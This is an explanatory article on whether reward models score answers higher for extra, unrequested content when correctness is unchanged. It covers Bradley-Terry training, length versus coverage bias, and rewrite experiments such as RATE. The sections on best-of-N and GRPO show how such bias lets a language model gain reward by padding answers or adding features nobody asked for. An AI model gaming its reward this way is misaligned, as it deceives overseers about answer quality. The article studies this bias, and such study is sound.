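# Whether reward models give higher scores to added content when correctness stays the same

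## How reward models score answers, and when a preference for more content is a bias

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a request and an answer and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how highly people would rate the answer. Developers use these numbers to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them because people cannot read them all, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Mistakes in the scores can therefore become recurring patterns in the language model's answers.

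Reward models may have a coverage bias, which means they score an answer higher when it has an extra section, feature or edge case that the request did not call for and that makes the answer no more correct. Coverage bias resembles length bias, a better-known fault that *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes as a tendency to give long responses high scores however helpful they are. Longer answers usually contain more, so the two biases tend to occur together, and much of the difficulty in studying coverage bias is separating it from length bias.

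### From preference pairs to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from an ordinary language model. They add a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of a finished answer into a single number, then train the model on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, began as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters, and was trained in a single pass through human preference pairs.

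The Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects the scores to the labels. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it in this form, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ the score of the rejected one:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs:

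$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores, 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Training to reduce this loss therefore raises the score of whichever answer was labeled as better relative to the other.

The loss takes into account which answer in a pair was chosen, but not whether it won on accuracy, tone or an extra section. If chosen answers tend to contain more than rejected ones, giving higher scores to more content will lower the loss, whether or not the content was what people liked. The *HelpSteer2* paper (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which presents a dataset of rated answers, notes that a model trained on simple chosen-or-rejected labels can come to associate quality with length, because longer responses do tend to be more helpful. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj,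 Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) suggests that length may matter in training data because it goes along with comprehensiveness. If so, some apparent length bias could be a bias toward coverage.

The labels can also be mistaken. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats them as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

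Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding the same constant to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that Bradley-Terry scores can therefore be used only to compare answers to the same prompt. So a test for coverage bias has to compare a fuller and a plainer answer to the same prompt.

How much a gap in scores matters depends on what developers do with the scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists data filtering and selection among finished answers as uses alongside RLHF training. In best-of-N, the usual form of selection, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the best (*RM-Bench*, 2024). Even a tiny gap decides the outcome here. If a needless extra section adds 0.01 to the score and all else is equal, the reward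 model picks the answer with that section every time.

The size of the score gap also matters in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes how GRPO, a common training algorithm, works. The language model being trained writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's mean. Suppose four equally correct answers score 2, 2, 2 and 3, and the last scores higher only because it includes a feature nobody asked for. The mean is 2.25. The answer with the feature is 0.75 above the mean and becomes more likely, while the others are 0.25 below it and become less likely, even though all four are equally correct.

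### Reward models, judges and rubric graders

Some scores in this literature come from LLM judges or rubric graders rather than trained reward models. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare answers, with no special training for the task. A rubric grader is a language model that checks an answer against a written list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria it marks as met. Bharadwaj and colleagues use "preference models" for both trained reward models and LLM judges, but they report results for each.

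Trained reward models, judges and rubric graders can score added content higher for different reasons. A trained reward model learns to do so from its preference data, whether or not anyone intended it. A judge may do so because of its prompt. Lambert reproduces the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, which lists "depth, creativity, and level of detail" among the factors to consider but also tells the judge not to let length influence the result. A judge that scores a fuller answer higher under that prompt is arguably following instructions. With a rubric grader, extra content should raise the score only where a criterion asks for it or is worded loosely enough to count it. Results about judges or rubric graders are therefore at best indirect evidence about trained reward models.

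### Five answers to one request

Take the request "Write a Python function that sorts a list of dates, earliest first." Two lines are enough:

```python
def sort_dates(dates):
    return sorted(dates)
```

The other four answers in the table below keep this function and add something to it.

| Answer | What it adds | Extra length | Extra points | Still correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Nothing | None | 0 | Yes |
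| Padded | "The function sorts the dates. The list it returns is the list of dates, sorted." | 15 words | 0 | Yes |
| Relevant detail | "`sorted` returns a new list, so the original list of dates keeps its old order." | 15 words | 1 | Yes |
| Unrequested feature | An optional `newest_first` setting that reverses the order | About 40 characters of code | 1 | Yes |
| False claim | "`sorted` rearranges the list in place, so the original list of dates loses its order." | 15 words | 1 | No |

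Length is the number of words, characters or tokens in an answer, regardless of content. Coverage is the number of distinct points, cases, features or deliverables. Correctness means that the answer does everything the request requires and contains no false statement or broken code. The answer with the false claim is therefore incorrect, even though its function works. An automatic test that runs only the code would pass all five answers.

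In the example, a bias toward length and a bias toward coverage would produce different scores. A score based only on length would be about the same for the padding, the relevant detail and the false claim, somewhat lower for the unrequested feature, and lowest for the minimal answer. A score based only on coverage would be the same for the padding and the minimal answer, and higher for the detail, the feature and the false claim. A score based only on correctness would be lowest for the false claim and equal for the other four. Real scores presumably mix all of these with tone, formatting and much else, so a single comparison between a long answer and a short one reveals very little about why one scored higher.

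Published studies seldom use the word coverage, and their terms don't match these distinctions exactly. The closest is "scope broadening", which He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *RewardExplainer*, a method for explaining the scores of trained reward models. It means adding adjacent applications or use cases beyond the immediate task, so that the answer seems more comprehensive than the request required. In their example, the question is what accuracy to expect from an updated model. The plain answer is around 70%, and the broadened answer also mentions precision and recall as related metrics. They distinguish this from "verbosity padding", which restates the 70% in other words. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, use "information mass" for the amount of information in an answer, and "informativeness" elsewhere means roughly the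 same.

Verbosity is a less precise term. On the HelpSteer2 rating scale, as *CDR-Bench* (2026) restates it, verbosity is the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for, which seems close to coverage. The scoring prompt in *AMoPO* (2025), a method for training on several rated qualities at once, counts a response as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". Such a rating gives padded and detailed answers the same score, so it cannot be used to distinguish length bias from coverage bias. Completeness, in turn, can be grouped with correctness. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) sorted annotators' written reasons by topic and used a single category for "correctness or completeness", which would include both annotators who liked an answer because it was right and those who liked it because it left nothing out.

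### When more content deserves a higher score

Many requests call for breadth. If someone asks what to check before buying a used car, eight sound checks are more helpful than three, so the longer list should score higher. The same is true of a literature search, a list of risks or a brainstorm, at least until the additions stop being useful.

Coverage can also be part of correctness. The annotation guidelines for *HelpSteer* (2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, define a correct response as one that has no mistakes and covers everything the instruction requires. If the person who wanted the dates sorted had mentioned that some entries are empty, the two-line function would crash on their data, and code to handle the empty entries would be a requirement. A preference for added content can therefore be coverage bias only if the answer already meets the request without it.

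Past that point, it is a matter of degree. Many readers would welcome the sentence about the original list keeping its order, and a slightly higher score for it hardly seems a fault. The `newest_first` setting is more doubtful, since someone has to read, test and maintain it. Malik and colleagues built a test for another purpose that is useful here. Ties, a part of their benchmark, uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on it if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. By that standard, in the dates example, a reward model has a mild leaning if it scores the unrequested feature 0.2 above the minimal answer and the false claim 3 below it, but a serious defect if it scores the false claim above the minimal answer.

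Another approach, used by Bharadwaj and colleagues, is to compare a scorer's choices with those of human raters. On their account, an ideal scorer would favor the altered version of an answer about as often as people do. By this standard, a preference for an unrequested feature is not a bias if most raters share it. This is partly reasonable, because reward models are meant to predict human preferences. But raters who compare two answers quickly may reward apparent thoroughness that they would not value after using the code for a month. What the request calls for and what raters choose will sometimes differ, so whether a study finds a bias can depend on which standard it applied.

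More preference data would not remove the problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature of answers spurious if, with the prompt and the other features held fixed, an answer's true quality does not on average depend on it. They note that preference data alone cannot fully identify spurious features, because many different reward functions fit the same comparisons. Coverage does not fit this definition well. It matters for open-ended requests, so in any mixed set of prompts it would count as relevant overall, even if it is worthless for half of them. A preference for coverage suits the used-car question, and the bias lies in applying it to the list of dates too. A test that averages over all kinds of request could easily miss this.

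### Why correctness is hard to hold fixed

An obvious test is to add content to an answer, keep its correctness the same and see whether the score rises. Correctness is hard to hold constant, because each new statement could be wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for biographies of different lengths, split each one into single facts and checked these against Wikipedia and Google Search. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500 words. The longer texts also contain more facts. If the number of facts grew in proportion to the number of words, the number of unsupported facts rose more than eightfold.

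The researchers tested whether early errors lead to later ones and found only a weak, short-lived effect. They conclude that later errors arise mainly because the model runs out of facts it can state most reliably and then turns to less certain ones. So when someone asks a language model for more, what it adds is likely to be its least reliable material. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but an experimenter who has a model write the fuller answers still needs to check the additions separately. Otherwise, the additions may contain mistakes that lower the fuller answer's score, or that the scorer misses when it rates that answer higher.

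An added edge case raises a different problem, because it can change what the correct answer is. Suppose an answer to the dates request adds a line that drops empty entries before sorting. The minimal function stops with an error on an empty entry, while the extended function returns a shorter list without warning. That may be what the user wants for a calendar display, but in a billing system it could hide missing records. The request does not specify how to handle empty entries, so nobody can say that the two functions are equally correct without first deciding what the user needed.

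Even edits meant only to add length tend to add new claims. One example from Bharadwaj and colleagues starts with the plain claim that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version, which they use to illustrate length bias, adds jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and the hormone cortisol. It also weakens "improves" to "may experience". If a reward model scored this version higher, the reason could be the extra words, the extra claims or the more cautious wording.

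## Correlations in preference data and in reward scores

The simplest way to look for a bias toward longer or fuller answers is to check whether scores or preference labels rise with the length of unedited answers or the amount of content in them. Most such studies measure length, since a computer can count words far more easily than distinct points.

### Scores and length

In an early example, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model on HH, a collection of chatbot replies that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used it to score 4,000 answers from a language model, and the scores rose strongly with length. They considered this a fault because length alone should not determine whether an answer is helpful or harmless.

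Some developers have since curated their preference data to discourage verbosity. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured the association between answer length and score in four recent reward models and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. The RewardBench 2 figures below are rank correlations before any correction. A rank correlation is 1 if longer answers always score higher, 0 if there is no overall tendency, and −1 if longer answers always score lower.

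| Reward model | RewardBench 2, all prompts pooled | AlpacaEval, within each prompt | GSM8K, within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

On RewardBench 2, longer answers tend to score higher with all five models, though less so with the recent ones. The figures for AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, are ordinary correlations from a different test, in which Fein and colleagues computed the correlation across 64 answers to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. These correlations are much weaker, and slightly negative for some models. Measuring within prompts explains at least part of the difference, since on the AlpacaEval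 answers alone, the average absolute correlation was 0.316 with all prompts pooled and 0.10 within prompts.

Pooling answers to different prompts can create a correlation between length and score that doesn't exist for any single prompt. Suppose one person asks for the capital of Australia and another asks for a three-day plan for Rome. Two correct answers to the first question have 10 and 20 words and score 1.2 and 1.0. Two plans for Rome have 400 and 500 words and score 4.2 and 4.0. The shorter answer scores higher for both requests, but the correlation between length and score across all four answers is 0.98.

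Ordinary reward model training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves the general level of scores free to vary from one prompt to the next. These levels still carry some information about answer quality. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to pick the top 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts, then picked again after subtracting from each score the average for other answers to the same prompt. The second selection was worse by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, so prompts with high scores overall tended to have better answers. If those answers were also longer, part of a correlation between length and score pooled across prompts would come from a real difference in quality. The within-prompt figures matter more for coverage bias, since best-of-N and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt.

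*PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, reports an overall correlation of 0.31 between length and reward in a sample of 5,000 prompts with five answers each, about the same as for the recent 8B models on RewardBench 2. The reward model picked the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Chosen answers averaged 5,343 characters and rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. This modest tendency to favor longer answers could come from extra words, extra content or better answers.

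### Choices in the Skywork training data

Reward models learn from preference labels, so a tendency in their scores may come from those labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, which combines several datasets. All four reward models in their study had been trained on this data. For each pair, they recorded which features the chosen and rejected answers had. They measured length in tokens and used GPT-4o to help identify answers that were formatted as lists, used jargon or were vague.

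A choice between two answers can show whether people like a feature only when one answer has it and the other doesn't. In such pairs, annotators chose the answer formatted as a list 65.5% of the time and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a reward model that could use only the feature in question would learn to score the list-formatted answer about 0.64 higher than the other answer, and the answer with jargon about 0.18 higher. Real reward models use much more information, and the percentages don't show that annotators liked lists for their own sake, because some requests call for a list and the 65.5% isn't adjusted for that.

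Bharadwaj and colleagues also report an average correlation of −0.12 between features and human preferences, and one of +0.36 between features and a reward model's preferences. Both averages come from pairs of answers that GPT-4o had edited to strengthen one feature, though they are easy to misread as facts about the training data. Across these pairs, the researchers correlated the difference in the feature between the two answers with which answer won. The winner was the majority choice of three people for the −0.12, and the answer that the reward model scored higher for the +0.36. Each figure is a mean over five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. On average, people slightly disfavored the answer with more of the feature, while the reward model clearly favored it.

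Bharadwaj and colleagues computed a third correlation on the 2,500 training pairs and their original labels. It was positive for structure and jargon, and close to the human correlation on the edited pairs for length, vagueness and sycophancy. They suggest that reward models may amplify slight patterns in their training data into strong preferences. That explanation fits jargon better than structure, because the training labels favor structure more than jargon, yet reward models and people agreed most about the edited pairs on structure.

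Of the five features, vagueness is the closest to coverage, but its definition, touching on many aspects superficially, combines breadth with a lack of detail. A correlation with vagueness could reflect either.

### Features that predict the labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues decided beforehand which features to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead used an algorithm to identify features in seven preference datasets. They studied the preference labels, so their results concern what a reward model could learn, not how any particular model scores responses.

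Movva and colleagues converted both answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few active components, then reduced these differences to 32 features per dataset, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature after comparing five pairs in which that feature was strong. A second model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded the feature if the results did not match its actual values. They then estimated how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when the difference in word count is held fixed.

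The table shows the features closest to thoroughness, detail or scope, in shortened wording. The changes are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (votes by chatbot users) | Structured, detailed content with examples and tools | +3 | 14% |
| | Terse response | +5 | 9% |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Broad, many-sided approach that singles out no element | +3 | 13% |
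| HH | Verbose, detailed response | +2 | 25% |
| | Specific details that the user can act on | +6 | 5% |
| PRISM (contested topics) | Informative answer of several sentences, not a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 | 23% |
| | One high-level response without lists or steps | +5 | 16% |
| Reddit (comments compared by upvotes) | Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29 | 20% |
| | Concise, direct advice without extra elaboration | +31 | 19% |
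| | Detailed answer of several sentences with explanations | −10 | 30% |
| PKU (safety) | Verbose, reflective essay, not a concise answer | +10 | 12% |
| | Brief reply without detail or explanation | −28 | 16% |
| Tulu (a mixture of sources) | Short, minimal response | −34 | 42% |
| | Extra content in place of a one-word label | −11 | 3% |

Whether longer replies do better depends on the dataset. Short replies do badly in PKU and Tulu, while terse ones do slightly better than average in Chatbot Arena, and on Reddit both long explanations and concise advice do well. The smallest figures may be noise, since only 7 of the 22 features in Chatbot Arena were statistically significant predictors of the labels. The largest figure, in PRISM, mostly reflects the difference between answers and non-answers. The meaning of "long" is also unclear, because the analysis already adjusts for word count. The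 feature closest to coverage itself is "broad, many-sided" in Community Alignment, which adds only 3 points.

A stronger preference for coverage could still be present in these labels. For part of the Community Alignment data, annotators explained their choices in writing. One preferred a response because it "brings up the widest range of interesting content", which is a clear preference for coverage, but the algorithm's top feature for that pair was a focus on arts and creative expression. In the HH data, the features achieved only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, so the weak result for detailed responses there provides little evidence about a preference for coverage.

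Unrequested content sometimes counted against an answer. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. Movva and colleagues think the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. They doubt that the annotators were indifferent to the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as center or left-leaning. For example, one person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping. This is some evidence that people do not reward every addition, although such answers often changed the subject instead of adding to an otherwise complete reply.

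The analysis also provides little evidence about correctness. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, because correctness might dominate the labels there. They caution that their features correlate with annotators' choices but may not cause them.

### Why these correlations cannot show coverage bias

Good answers often contain more, because a writer who knows the subject is more likely to include everything necessary and to add something useful. Suppose four people explain how to change a flat tire, which takes five essential steps. A scorer gives one point for each essential step and ignores everything else.

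| Answer | Essential steps | Extra tips | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 60 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 90 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 120 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 160 | 5 |

This scorer has no coverage bias, yet its scores correlate at 0.76 with the number of extra tips and 0.92 with the number of words. Only the comparison between C and D shows that the tips don't raise the score. Conversely, a scorer that counted only the tips could easily appear to measure correctness fairly well, because it would rank the more complete answer higher in four of the five pairs that differ in essential steps and tie on the fifth.

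Shen and colleagues describe length as a confounding factor because it may share a cause with the qualities people want, or because annotators may simply favor longer text. Coverage is correlated with both length and quality, which makes the effects of the three harder to separate. Adjusting for word count, as Movva and colleagues do, removes at most the effect of length. Adjusting for quality as well would require a separate measure of it, and a measure based on human ratings might already include the raters' preference for fuller answers.

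The result also depends on which answers are in the sample. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward's reliance on a set of features as the coefficients of the best linear fit to the reward, and they stress that these coefficients depend on both the reward and the sample. In the tire example, a sample with only C and D would show no link between tips and score. The same reward model could therefore look biased toward coverage on a benchmark full of incomplete answers but not on a benchmark of complete ones.

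A weak correlation between length and score could also hide a real bias. If the additions in longer answers are often wrong, as in the biographies that Zhao and colleagues checked, a reward model might raise the score for the added content and lower it for the errors, leaving little correlation. The sign of the correlation can also be misleading. Scores from the four recent reward models rise with length on RewardBench 2, but when Fein and colleagues had correct math solutions rewritten at greater length, the same models ranked the longer versions above wrong solutions less often than they did the shorter versions.

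## Experiments that edit a response and compare its scores

Correlations don't show whether a reward model scores an answer highly for its extra content or for something that tends to accompany it. A more direct test is to edit an answer and score both versions. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, which keeps everything except one attribute as similar as possible. If the version with more content scores higher, the added content is the most likely reason. But an edit almost always changes more than one thing, so the value of these experiments depends on what else changed.

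### How counterfactual editing works

Most experiments of this kind follow the same steps. Researchers collect prompts and answers, then ask a language model to rewrite each answer with more of some attribute and to change nothing else. The reward model scores both versions. The researchers subtract the original's score from the edited version's and average the differences over all $N$ pairs:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i)\right]$$

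Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ the original answer, $y_i'$ the edited answer and $r$ the reward model's score.

The wording of the instruction for editing the response determines what the experiment measures. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking for a more helpful response. Adding "providing additional relevant information or clarification" makes the request more precise, but it also makes the experiment close to a test of coverage.

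They also point out that adding an attribute to answers that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from answers that have it. The effect of adding matters more for coverage bias, because the worry is that a language model in training will get a higher reward by putting more into its answers.

Rewriting a response can change its score through edits that weren't requested. GPT-4o, which did the rewriting for Reber and colleagues, nearly always corrected typos, whatever else the instruction asked for. When short answers contain typos and their longer versions don't, the average difference in score may reflect both the added length and the corrected typos.

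### Rewriting twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) corrects for the rewriter's own effect on the score by rewriting each answer a second time. Suppose a short answer scores $s$, making it longer changes the score by $a$, and passing it through the rewriter changes the score by $e$, whatever the instruction. The longer version then scores $s + a + e$, so comparing it with the original gives $a + e$. RATE has the language model turn the longer version back into a short one, which scores $s + e$ because it has been through the rewriter too. The difference in score between the two rewritten versions is $a$, the effect of length alone.

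One published example answers the question of why shaking our arms and legs after a stretch makes them feel better. The scores are on the scale of ArmoRM, one of the reward models in the study.

| Version | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 | 0.1134 |
| Longer rewrite | 117 | 0.1267 |
| Longer rewrite, shortened again | 56 | 0.1377 |

The longer rewrite scores 0.013 above the original but 0.011 below the shortened rewrite, so length appears to raise the score in the first comparison and lower it in the second. This may be partly because the original contains a garbled clause about muscles contracting, which both rewrites fix.

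Reber and colleagues also list ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations. When one version is the original and the other a rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. When both versions are rewrites, the longer one scores higher in only five cases, and the average difference falls to 0.002. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect of length, but in this sample most of the apparent reward for length disappears when both versions are rewrites.

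The researchers also tested the method on a case where the true effect should be about zero. They planted typos in movie reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much beginning with a vowel changed the score. One review with typos scored −7.6. Its first rewrite began with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, still had no typos and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Over the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers planted more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

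For several leading reward models of the time, RATE's estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than those from comparing unedited long and short texts. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. One of the models came from a project to reduce length bias and other faults in an earlier model, and its improvement was smaller by RATE's estimate than by the unedited comparison. These results give reason to distrust correlations between length and score in unedited answers. They are weaker evidence about coverage, because the editing instruction was only to make texts longer or shorter.

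RATE gives the right average if two assumptions hold. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on whether it adds or removes the attribute, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the attribute.

Both assumptions are doubtful for coverage. A rewriter that adds content has to come up with new material, which may be wrong, while one that removes content only has to choose what to keep. He and colleagues had two LLM judges rate plain rewrites on a scale from 1 to 10. The averages were about 9.4 for adding an attribute, and 8.0 and 8.4 for removing one. This suggests that rewriting errors depend on whether the attribute is added or removed, but the ratings don't show whether the weaker rewrites changed other things or left some of the attribute in place. The second assumption would fail if, for example, a reward model penalized a clumsy sentence more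 in a brief answer than in a thorough one.

The order of the rewrites also matters. In the study by Reber and colleagues, one original response summarized a conversation about treatments for anxiety and scored 0.164. Asked for a less helpful version, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. Asked to make that version more helpful, GPT-4o replied with a request for more details, which scored 0.040. The first rewrite had removed the content, so GPT-4o could not restore it in the second. RATE's estimate for this response is the difference between the two rewrites' scores, −0.007, which would suggest that helpfulness slightly lowers the score. Adding content first and removing it afterward largely avoids this problem.

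### Skew rate and miscalibration rate

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE in that safer order. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it with more of an attribute, then rewrote the result with less of it. The researchers compared the two rewrites by counting how often each scored higher, rather than averaging the score differences.

For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model gives a higher score to the version with more of the attribute, and 0 otherwise. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most human raters prefer that version, and 0 otherwise. Then:

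$$\text{skew rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response with more of the attribute. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the higher-scoring response is not the one most people prefer. For example, if the fuller response scores higher only in the first two of four pairs, and most people prefer it only in the last two, the skew rate is 50% for both the model and people. The miscalibration rate is 100%, because the model and people favor different responses in every pair.

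Neither rate depends on the size of the score gap. If the fuller version scores 0.1 higher in nine pairs and 2 lower in the tenth, the skew rate is 90%, but the fuller version scores 0.11 lower on average. The skew rate is therefore more useful for predicting best-of-N selection than training, where the size of the gap also matters.

### Breadth, length and three other attributes

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their four Skywork-trained reward models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters, on 100 questions for each of five attributes. They also collected three human judgments on each pair of responses. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that contained an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used 78 questions that people had written about research on language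 technology and generated 22 similar ones.

The table gives averages over the four reward models. "More" means the version with more of the attribute.

| Attribute | Reward models prefer more | People prefer more | Miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below 44% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Above 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Above 50% |
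| Sycophancy | Less often than people | More often than the reward models | 40.6% |

The limit for length follows from the other figures, since the average miscalibration rate over the five attributes was 39.4%.

The vagueness edit comes closest to a test of coverage. The instructions were for the vague version to seem comprehensive by touching briefly on more aspects, and for the other version to go deeper into the aspect most relevant to the question, at roughly the same length. Each pair therefore compares many broad claims with a few specific ones, and word count should explain little of the result. The reward models tended to score the vague version higher, while people usually preferred the more detailed one.

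This is some evidence that the reward models overvalue breadth, but it doesn't isolate the effect of added content, because the vague version also loses detail. Format may also have affected the scores. In the one pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues print at length, the specific version is prose and the vague version is a bulleted list with eight labeled points. The same reward models preferred structured answers in 89.5% of pairs, so if many of the vague versions were lists, format could explain some of the apparent preference for breadth.

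The choice of questions also limits the result. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose scientific questions because these call for detailed, unambiguous answers, so a shallow overview clearly fails. A broad answer might be the better one if someone asked what to check before buying a used car. Three of the researchers judged these pairs because the questions required expert knowledge. They agreed unanimously on 56 of the 98 pairs with a clear majority, more than the raters did for any other attribute, but they knew what the study was meant to find.

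The result for length is harder to interpret. The instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but the longer version in the exercise example also contains new facts, so a reward model's preference for such versions could be a bias toward length or toward coverage. People may have disliked the extra words, the extra facts or the stiffer prose.

The human judgments are also less reliable here. The paid raters preferred the longer version in 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, but all three agreed in only 14. With only 89 pairs, the sampling error on each percentage is roughly 10 points, so the reward models' 60.1% rate of preferring the longer version is barely distinguishable from an even split. The 26-point gap between reward models and people is too large to be chance. If the two had chosen independently at these rates, they would have disagreed on about 53%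 of pairs. They disagreed on fewer than 44%, so the reward models' scores partly matched the raters' judgments about which longer versions were better.

The skew rate alone is not enough to establish a bias, as the results for structure show. The reward models chose the structured version nearly nine times out of ten, but so did people, so by the human standard there was little to correct. The paper prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery, which is presumably a printing error. If the researchers really used that instruction, the plainer versions may have kept much of their structure.

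Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which likewise favored edited versions and often disagreed with people. The prompt asked the judges which response was better without mentioning detail or thoroughness, so the instructions do not explain the result.

### Longer solutions to math problems

Grade-school math allows a stricter test because each problem has one right answer. Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. They had the same model rewrite the correct solution, with instructions to add explanation and context, describe each step thoroughly, and make it at least two to three times longer without changing the answer. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184, and the rewritten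 ones 477.

Five trained reward models then scored the solutions. If verbosity made no difference, a reward model would rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, no matter which version of the correct solution it scored.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
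| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, identified the correct solution no more often than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths. Its success with the verbose solutions therefore almost certainly came from giving higher scores to longer or fuller text.

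The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, and all four scored a short wrong solution above it for a substantial minority of problems. AllenAI-Llama-8B did so for 43.8% of problems, compared with 18.8% when the correct solution was concise. Fein and colleagues think that efforts to remove length bias from the training data went too far and introduced a bias against long responses.

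Another explanation is that the rewriting introduced mistakes. Fein and colleagues describe checking the answers in the short solutions but don't mention checking those in the rewrites. A small model that writes nearly 500 words about a simple problem may well make a false statement even if it reaches the right answer, and a good reward model should lower the score for that.

The experiment also used only one rewrite, so the verbose solutions had been rewritten but the incorrect ones had not. If rewriting tends to improve the prose, as in the example about stretching, the true penalty for verbosity would be larger than the one in the table.

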